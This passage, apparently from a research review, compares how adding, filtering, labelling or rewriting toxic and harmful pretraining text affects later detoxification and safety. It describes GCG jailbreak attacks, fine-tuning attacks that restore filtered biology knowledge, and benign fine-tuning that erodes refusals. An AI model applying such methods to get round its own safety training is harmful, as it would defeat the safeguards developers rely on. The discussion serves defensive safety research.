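After fine-tuning, exposure makes little difference to toxicity. The ToxiGen score is 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the exposed one. Fine-tuning lowered the exposed model's RealToxicityPrompts score by 20 points and the clean model's by only three. So it removed the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had added but did little beyond that, leaving both models at about the same level.

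Exposure has a much larger benefit with DPO. With 10% 4chan text, the ToxiGen score falls from 38.9 to 27.5 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.7 to 13.0, while loss is only 0.02 higher. The clean model needs strong steering to reach a similar RealToxicityPrompts score, and its loss is then 2.88. The DPO results also reduce some of the doubts about steering raised by the comparison at equal loss, because the exposed model is far ahead on the test where steering gave it no lasting advantage.

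The gap may arise because DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also trains on bad answers. If the exposed model represents abusive language more distinctly, then training against it in a few pairs might reduce abuse in general, with less effect in the clean model. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that both answers in a preference pair sound like an assistant, so training on them moves the exposed model away from writing like an internet forum, but fine-tuning on instructions should do the same, and it gave almost no advantage.

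None of the data used to fine-tune the models or train them with DPO targeted toxicity. For fine-tuning, the team used general collections of instructions, some of them about mathematics and code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general set of preferences between answers, and this did practically nothing to reduce the clean model's toxicity. Other researchers have dramatically reduced the toxicity of ordinary base models by using DPO with pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. The experiment therefore shows only that exposure helps when preference training doesn't target toxicity. A developer who wanted a less toxic model would use pairs about toxicity, and the clean model might then match the exposed one.

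### The turn after about 10%

With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Fine-tuning and DPO produced similar curves with flatter bottoms. For both methods, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and the RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%, but each score differed by less than one point between those two mixtures. The data can therefore only place the best share somewhere between 10% and 15%.

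One would expect a curve like this if the benefit of exposure levels off while the harm keeps growing. The benefit is the clearer representation, and that improvement did level off in the toy experiment. The harm is default toxicity, which kept rising up to 20% 4chan text. The DPO results on ToxiGen fit this explanation reasonably well. With each extra 5% of 4chan text, the score falls by 5.0 points, then by 6.5, then by 0.6, and finally rises by 2.5.

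The fixed settings could also have affected the steering results, because the team steered 30 heads in every model. If more heads contribute to abusive output as exposure increases, 30 heads would be a smaller share of them in the models trained on the most 4chan text. Testing different numbers of heads on each mixture would show whether the best number changes.

10% is not necessarily the right share for other models, and Li and colleagues say practitioners would have to find the right amount by experiment. The number of examples may matter rather than their share, as Merullo and colleagues found for facts. If so, about 2.2 billion tokens of abusive text might be enough at any scale. That is about 0.02% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, and light filtering very likely leaves that much in anyway.

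### The jailbreak test

Li and colleagues also attacked four of their models with GCG, using 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. GCG is a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model answers it. The attacker needs access to the model's weights.

| Attack success rate | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 80% | 46% |
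| Exposed model | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering clearly helped both models. Whether exposure added anything is much less certain. With 200 requests per model, the standard error of the difference between the two steered models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

or about five percentage points. The difference is 7.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. If both models faced the same 200 requests, a test that compares them request by request could be more sensitive. It would reach the usual threshold for significance only if the models differed on no more than about 58 requests, and Li and colleagues don't give results for individual requests.

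Here too, strong steering leaves the exposed model with a higher loss than the clean model (3.23 versus 2.88). A model that writes worse text is also less able to produce a usable harmful answer, so some attacks may have failed because the exposed model wrote poorly. The fair comparison would have been to attack the exposed model under medium steering, but the team doesn't report that result.

These were also base models that had never learned to refuse requests. Their steering vector targeted toxic language, while most AdvBench requests are for help with harmful acts. It's a little surprising that steering against toxicity worked as well as it did. One possible explanation is that it made the models less fluent in general.

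### Other explanations for the main result

Two training runs per mixture are too few to show how much results vary between runs. This matters most for small differences, such as those between 10% and 15% or between the steered models on RealToxicityPrompts at high loss. Random variation is unlikely to explain a halved ToxiGen score, or the DPO results, which change fairly smoothly from one mixture to the next.

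The extra training from the added text is also an unlikely explanation on its own. The exposed model trained on eleven percent more tokens, yet its loss on OpenWebText was slightly higher. However, Li and colleagues checked the effect of equal training only on MMLU, not on toxicity.

The style of the added text is a more serious problem. Posts on 4chan have their own slang, formatting and subjects, almost none of which appear in C4. A model trained on both might learn to treat forum posts as a separate kind of text that contains most of the abuse. Detoxification could then work by steering the model away from forum-style writing. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model represents toxicity better, and it might fail for abuse written like a newspaper column or a polite email. ToxiGen provides some evidence against this explanation. Its statements look nothing like forum posts,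 yet probes still separated toxic statements from benign ones slightly better in the model trained with 4chan text.

The team could have controlled for both longer training and unfamiliar style by training another model with 2.2 billion added tokens from a forum with an equally odd style but little abuse. If that model had been as hard to detoxify as the clean one, the result would have ruled out both explanations.

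The clean baseline is also unusual. Many web corpora contain some abuse even after filtering, so developers rarely choose between none and 10%. The DPO results suggest that going from 5% to 10% still helps, but they don't show whether it would help if the existing abuse came from thousands of different sites.

Finally, none of the experiments tests whether detoxification lasts, so the exposed model's advantage after DPO is established only for the end of training. This omission is strange because the case for exposure rests on the assumption that post-training only bypasses toxic mechanisms, and the exposed model has more toxicity to revert to. It scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts before any intervention and 13.0 after DPO. Briefly fine-tuning the detoxified models on harmless data, and on a few toxic examples, would show whether the exposed model returns to its old level faster than the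 clean model does.

### Replications and related experiments

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the Olmo-1B experiment, no extension of it to larger models and no direct rebuttal. Other researchers cite it fairly often without testing it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), for example, mentions its claim as counterintuitive when discussing related work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a Geodesic Research study of how text about AI systems affects the models that train on it, presents its results as agreeing with Li and colleagues. The agreement is looser than that suggests, because the study's most helpful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then decides against it, while 4chan posts contain the abuse without any such decision.

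The nearest independent test comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from pretraining, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and asked whether the resulting models were harder to control on medical questions. They fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The outcome depended on how they had filtered:

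- When they had replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker, the model refused held-out health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary questions no more than before.
- When they had let the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- When they had removed whole medical documents, the model generalised badly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

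Rathi and Radford argue that the first result, in which the model with the least exposure was the easiest to control, is not a counterexample, because their model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't, which is easy. A model trained on clean text, however, has seen most of the words that appear in insults and has to recognise when people use them abusively. They support this with a further probe test, in which the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed together.

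This sensible distinction limits both findings. A model can learn to refuse a whole subject it knows nothing about, so exposure isn't necessary for every kind of control. Exposure may still matter when the model has to make fine distinctions within familiar language, as with toxicity. But this explanation is partly conjecture, because Rathi and Radford never trained models on different amounts of toxic text.

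The closest evidence on durability is an experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made several copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, a successor to the model Li and colleagues used, and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those answers. All copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback.

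After fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then made both refuse less, although it was not meant to attack their safety training. Over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. The standard deviation over three seeds was below one point for each. The gap between them was largest on XSTest, where the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, used in place of DPO, produced a similar gap.

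Text about harm in pretraining can make a safety behaviour more durable, though the difference can be invisible in a test right after fine-tuning. This is doubtful support for raw exposure, because the harmful text always came with a critique or a correction. No copy of the model trained on the harmful text alone, so the protection may come from the corrections. Moral discussion by itself wasn't enough, since a copy that trained on general prose about values and the behaviour of AI models gained little or nothing.

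Timing also mattered. Lu and colleagues found protection only when the safety text came last, and the effect nearly disappeared when that final stage was tiny compared with the training before it. Li and colleagues describe 4chan text as a share of the whole pretraining corpus, not as a final stage. If timing matters in the same way for toxicity, their mixtures might give little protection against later training.

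Both studies also ran DPO on UltraFeedback. It made Li and colleagues' exposed model less toxic, but it made every copy in this comparison more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer who checked only the toxicity score after DPO could miss the second effect.

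## Removing harmful text before pretraining

Li and colleagues added abuse to C4, an already filtered corpus. Other researchers have removed harmful text from a corpus and trained new models on the rest. Filtering out abuse makes a model less toxic by default, but a good deal of toxicity remains. Filtering out specialised knowledge works much better, and the effect can last through long attempts to undo it.

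### Filtering C4 more strictly

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on versions of C4 that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on the Perspective API. They trained all four models for the same number of steps. The table gives toxicity probability, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

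| Documents removed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter mostly removed text that few people would call toxic. That filter achieved more than half of the total improvement on harmless prompts. The strictest filter discarded nearly four-fifths of the corpus, but the model trained on the rest still produced toxic text for 17% of harmless prompts and 41% of toxic ones.

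Filtering the output of the model trained on unfiltered data worked better than filtering the training data. For each continuation, the team drew up to four samples and kept the first one that a separate classifier rated as clean, or the least toxic if none passed. This lowered toxicity probability to 0.05 on harmless prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones. Output filtering did better even though the data filters had an advantage, because the team used the Perspective API both to filter the training data and to score the results. Combining the output filter with the strictest data filter lowered the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.08.

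Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, its loss was about the same as that of a model with 417 million parameters trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 0.9 on the most toxic documents, which was partly intended, but it also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic ones.

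### Steering a model trained on less toxic text

Welbl and colleagues also used PPLM to steer both the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one. This test is directly relevant to the case for exposure, which Li and colleagues made four years later.

| Toxicity probability, before → after PPLM | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.87 → 0.76 |
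| Strictly filtered model | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.37 |

PPLM's classifier, which uses the model's own activations, was somewhat less accurate on the filtered model. Its F1 score, which combines how many toxic texts it catches with how often the texts it flags are toxic, was 0.73 instead of 0.78. This agrees with Li and colleagues' claim that a model represents toxicity less clearly if it was trained on less of it. But steering reduced toxicity by about the same proportion in both models, and the filtered model ended up far less toxic.

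Removing toxic text from C4 lowered toxicity after steering in one study, and adding more lowered it in the other. This is more likely due to differences between the experiments than to C4 being about the worst corpus to start from. PPLM is a different method from ITI, the strictly filtered model was much worse at prediction, and the team didn't compare the steered models at equal loss. They also ran PPLM on a tenth of the prompts. The filtering result still shows that a model with less exposure to toxic text isn't necessarily harder to steer.

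### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model or method. The interventions reduced toxicity in the human ratings as well as in the classifier's scores. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average human rating fell from about 0.10 for the unfiltered model to 0.03 for the strictly filtered one, on a scale from 0 (every rater found the text harmless) to 1 (every rater found it toxic).

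The agreement did not hold for the highest scores. After strong detoxification, human raters judged that most continuations with a Perspective API score above 0.75 were harmless. Mentions of minority groups were a common cause of these high scores. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". So the 17% and 41% in the first table probably overstate how much abuse remained.

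### Producing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues tested more filters, on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, including books, research papers and code, and a version of C4 without its original word filter. To measure how well each model could recognise toxicity, they fine-tuned it on datasets of labelled text and tested it on held-out examples. The last column below gives the average relative change across four such tests.

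| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the *least* toxic documents | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% |
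| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% |
| Removes documents with a listed bad word | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% |

Filtering reduces a model's toxicity more than it reduces its ability to detect toxicity. Filtering at 0.5 reduced toxicity on harmless prompts by more than a quarter and detection by less than 2%. Most of the loss in detection came with the strictest filter, mainly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard to classify. On its hardest part, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Each model had 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labelled examples, so fine-tuning evidently didn't make up for everything missing from pretraining. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced detection by only 2.7%, but it also reduced toxicity less, from 44.4% to 31.4% on harmless prompts.

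Filtering with the word list worked surprisingly well on harmless prompts, given that Gehman and colleagues achieved little by banning listed words during generation. Removing every document that contains a listed word probably works better because the rest of the document is often hostile too, so the model also sees fewer insults written in ordinary words.

Filtering for quality can increase toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues removed the documents that a classifier judged least like books, Wikipedia and similar sources. This improved most abilities but raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. One reason may be that books score high on quality but also contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic generation by about 10%.

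Toxicity filters also reduced performance on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller training set may be why. But removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised performance by 1.7%, so the kind of text removed matters as well as the amount. Documents with high toxicity scores were, on average, two and a half times as long as the rest of C4 and scored higher for quality.

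### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best results for filtering come from *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus, which was the case for more than 90%.
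2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

The stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document that had at least two listed terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining data.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. A model can answer many of them without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% right. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the choices together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

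The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the specialist papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack throughout. According to the paper, attackers can undo the usual safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

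The filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Ten thousand steps is also not many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its documents and questions, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect.

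### Removing single tokens

Removing a whole document wastes harmless text if only a sentence or two is harmful. Filtering by document can also miss short harmful passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical content. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

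The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, filtering tokens did less harm to ability in biology, a neighbouring subject, than filtering documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The largest models showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

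To express the size of the effect, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest models, the answer was about 1/30 of the filtered model's computation with document filtering, and about 1/7,000 with the method that replaces medical tokens with a blank marker. The second figure is probably an extrapolation. They increased training data in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model used only about

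$$\left(\frac{1800}{61}\right)^2 \approx 870$$

times as much as the smallest. The difference between the two kinds of filtering is still very large, and it grew with model size.

Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. That is a much weaker result for document filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different filters and tests, so it remains uncertain how durable document filtering is in general. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computation used to pretrain them.

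### Knowledge and manner

In both of these studies, the safeguard is that the model lacks the harmful information. If the model has no information about which mutation makes a virus spread through the air, someone who gets past a refusal obtains nothing useful. The model would have to work out the mutation, which is a research problem, or the attacker would have to supply it.

Toxicity is harder to filter out than medical knowledge because it is mostly a manner of writing. Rathi and Radford could replace almost all medical vocabulary with a blank marker, but cruelty has no comparable vocabulary. "Nobody would miss you" is a cruel thing to tell someone, yet every word in it is common in harmless text. A model can also learn how insults work from novels, news reports about bullying or a discussion of why a remark was hurtful. A filter strict enough to remove all of these sources would remove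 much of what people write about each other.

Abusive language is also easier to restore after filtering than specialist biology. An attacker needs thousands of technical documents, or a passage that already contains the answer, to restore the biology, but a hostile prompt may be enough to restore abuse. In the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the strictly filtered model's toxicity probability was 0.04 without a prompt and 0.41 with a toxic one. Much like the passage in the biology test, the toxic prompt gives the model an example of what training left out.

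*Deep Ignorance* proposes a similar distinction, between precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents and general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It suggests that Li and colleagues may be right about tendencies even though filtering works for knowledge. The researchers call this speculation, but they found some evidence for it when they attacked models from another project, Safety Pretraining, whose developers had filtered out many kinds of harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

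That comparison varies the model, corpus and filter as well as the kind of harm. A cleaner test, which none of these teams ran, would remove abuse from one copy of a corpus and specialist biology from another, train the same model on each, and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what is missing.

A coded slur for a small group has to be learned, so a model that never encountered it can't use it until someone supplies it. Filtering may therefore permanently remove some rare forms of abuse while leaving common ones almost untouched. If so, an average toxicity score would hide the benefit.

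### A comparison with image models

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, they trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing nudity, violence or hate. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts intended to produce unsafe images.

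| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Friedrich and colleagues found that more unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but most of the unsafe output remained after they filtered those images out. To check whether the filter had missed some, they rebuilt the collection using only images that four different classifiers all labeled safe, and the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. When they used the original filter with real photographs and other web images instead of computer-generated ones, the rate rose to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can probably combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures, much as a language model can build an insult from ordinary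 words.

The experiment also tested whether the share of harmful data matters more than the total amount, which Li and colleagues left open. A model trained on 96,000 unsafe images among one million produced more unsafe output than one trained on the same 96,000 among almost eight million (26.2% compared with 20.6%). Each unsafe image appears more often in training when the collection is smaller. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, the team trained a model for twice as long on a collection that was 0.6% unsafe, and its unsafe output hardly changed. For image models, the share seems to matter more. If the same is true of text, 2.2 billion tokens of abuse would have much less effect in a ten-trillion-token corpus than they had in Li and colleagues' experiment.

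Friedrich and colleagues didn't steer their models. They replaced the component that reads the prompt with SafeCLIP, a version trained to ignore unsafe concepts, and had to retrain the image model each time. Unsafe output fell from 20.6% to 13.0% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and from 16.6% to 9.6% when none were. The drop was slightly larger for the model with more exposure, but the clean model was still safer.

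Finally, they fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe output rose in every case. Among the models trained on about eight million images, the clean model had the largest increase, from 16.6% to 25.3%, about where the model with 5% unsafe images had started. It was still the safest of them, but its lead over the model with 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

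### How far this applies to text

The finding that applies most clearly to text is that a model can produce harmful output without training on harmful examples, since Welbl and colleagues saw something similar with strict filtering. The image models probably still had some exposure to unsafe material, though, because the component that processes the prompt had already been trained on other data. A language model trained from scratch has no such component. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the direction for unsafe concepts from this component's output, the model produced as many unsafe images as before, so the component is unlikely to be their only source.

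Other results from images don't carry over well to text. Unsafe training images made no difference on harmless prompts, but filtering text greatly reduced toxicity both on harmless prompts and with no prompt. Nudity and sexual content in generated images closely followed the training data, but hate, the category nearest to toxicity, didn't. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that hate in a picture depends more on context than on specific visual details. In text, the abusive words themselves are often in the training data, so filtering has more to remove.

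The fine-tuning result needs the most caution. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a language model's trained tendency to refuse, but these image models had not been trained to refuse. Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning may have made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones. A language model fine-tuned to write better might likewise write more convincing abuse, but none of the text experiments measured this. The closest test was in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering still helped after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but that test concerned knowledge.

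### When to remove harmful text

The case for removal is strongest when the harm depends on specific, rare facts and the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can disable refusals or turn off steering, but they can't easily restore thousands of missing documents. If the model can use a search engine, filtering needs a second safeguard, because the model may be able to look up the missing facts.

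Removing toxic text makes sense if people will use the base model as it is. A moderate filter is probably the best choice, since it provides much of the benefit and avoids most of the damage to the model's ability to predict text and detect toxicity. A company that controls its model's output has less reason to filter heavily, because checking a few samples before showing one to the user can reduce toxicity more and leaves the model's abilities intact. A developer who wants a model to moderate online comments should keep the toxic text, and might even remove some of the most harmless text.

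It is still unclear whether removal helps or hurts a developer who plans to steer or fine-tune the model against toxicity. Li and colleagues' results with ITI and DPO favour exposure, while the PPLM results favour removal. Neither study tested whether the lower toxicity would persist after further training.

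## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Removing a harmful document from the training data also removes its facts and a chance for the model to learn what harm looks like. Developers can instead keep the document and label it as harmful, or have another model rewrite it to preserve the facts and explain why the original was harmful. Either way, the model still learns about harmful subjects, but with a label or explanation that raw 4chan posts lack.

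### Labels before the text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early labelling method, conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. It works as follows:

1. An automatic scorer, such as a toxicity classifier, rates every segment of the training text.
2. The developer puts a "good" token before each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" token before each of the others.
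3. The model trains on all of the text with the usual next-token objective, so it learns what kind of text follows each token.
4. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies the good token.

If each document counts as one segment, an ideal model would learn

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P(\text{good}) & \text{if } x \text{ is acceptable,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

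Suppose 5% of documents are bad. After the good token, each acceptable document becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely, and each bad one has a probability of zero. An ideal model trained on a filtered corpus would learn the same distribution, so any advantage of labels over filtering must come from the ways real models fall short of the ideal. For example, the labelled corpus is larger, and a model that has learned to tell the two kinds of text apart may be better at avoiding the bad kind.

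Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to elicit it. The models did about as well on other tasks as those trained the ordinary way. Conditional training also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. But the models had only around 100 million parameters.

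Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two similar methods in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. MEDA adds a document's toxicity score to the text as a number, while INST adds an instruction that states in words whether the text is toxic. INST worked better, reducing toxicity probability by up to 61% while preserving accuracy on five standard tasks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, both methods did worse than weak steering of a model trained on 4chan text.

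Labels make toxic text easy to avoid, but unlike filtering, they also make it easy to request for anyone who can put the bad token before a prompt. A company can block that token in its own service, but not in a model whose weights are public.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral education

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several kinds of guidance in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens. They first scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score. They then made four kinds of training data from the documents that scored above 0:

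- **Rewritten text.** A Llama model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One source was a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, often connected to racism.
- **Refusals.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely declines and explains why.
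- **Moral education.** The Llama model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Harm tags.** The team inserted a special token at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to about 5% of its length, and never in safe text. Apparently this version trains on harmful text in its original wording, with the tags as a warning.

All the models then had the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they all refused nearly every harmful request in four standard benchmarks. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

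| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| … plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| … plus refusals | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus harm tags, used during generation | 8.4% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model trained on the safest data did worse than the one trained on raw data. Maini and colleagues explain that the model trained on the safest data had never seen unsafe patterns, so it hadn't learned how to respond to them. That is true only of pretraining, since it had seen harmful requests and refusals in post-training.

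The safest documents differ from raw web text in more than safety. There are fewer of them, so a model must either train for less time or see the same documents more often. A model trained on a random sample of raw text of the same size would show how much of the five-point difference in attack success comes from size alone. The safest documents are probably also less varied. Taking the higher of two scores catches more harmful text but wrongly flags more harmless text, and the lynching page shows how history can end up outside the safe set. Still, the smaller dataset didn't noticeably reduce general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.7%, compared with 42.8% for raw data. The team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

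The later rows provide better evidence for guidance than for exposure. Attack success was lower with rewritten text than with the raw originals, so the best data up to that point contained less raw harmful text. Refusals and moral education are even further from exposure, because they are much like post-training data moved into pretraining. A Llama model that already had safety training wrote all three kinds of text, so the new model may have learned Llama's cautious manner regardless of subject. Having Llama rewrite harmless documents in the same formats would test this, but the team didn't try it.

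In Maini and colleagues' results, moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, less than refusals (8.5) or rewritten text (10.2, compared with the safest documents alone), although they credit moral education with the largest gain. General ability stayed about the same throughout, at 42.9% with moral education included. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but models this small can hardly solve these problems.

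### How SafeBeam uses the tags

The last row of the table depends on a special way of generating text, which Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam. It is a modified form of beam search, which keeps several partial answers, or beams, and extends them in parallel. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends each beam with several of the most likely next tokens. Each extended text is a candidate.
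2. For each candidate, it asks the model how likely the harm tag would be as the following token.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the other half, it keeps the candidates that the model considers most likely as text. These become the new beams.

When the answer is complete, SafeBeam returns the most likely beam. Suppose there are two beams, "I will make him" and "I will ask him", and each gets two extensions:

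| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| I will make him regret | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| I will ask him to | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| I will make him suffer | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| I will ask him why | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two candidates. SafeBeam discards the two that begin "I will make him" and keeps the other two, although one of them is the least likely of the four.

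Of the pretraining methods, this is the most similar to activation steering, since the developer plans the means of control in advance and trains the model to support it. SafeBeam has two drawbacks. It has to run the model on every candidate, which took four runs in this example instead of two. It also always discards half of the candidates, however harmful they are, so if all four were threats, it would keep the two mildest.

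Maini and colleagues argue that the tags have to be in the pretraining data. After benign fine-tuning, attack success was about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and saw the tags only in instruction tuning, and about 8% for a model pretrained with them. But the model pretrained with tags apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had already reduced attack success to 20.0%, so the fair comparison is with each model's own starting point. Late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8%, and early tags by about 12, from 20.0%. Early tags still look better, especially as a proportion, but much of the gap between 30% and 8% comes from the other data.

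### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data to test whether it matters when this guidance begins. They trained each model on safe documents alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten text, refusals and, in one version, harm tags. The 100% model was trained without any of these additions.

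They generated answers both with SafeBeam and with top-k sampling, the ordinary method, which picks each token at random from the most likely few (here ten). The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Best start with top-k sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
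| GCG attack | little difference | 20% or 60% |

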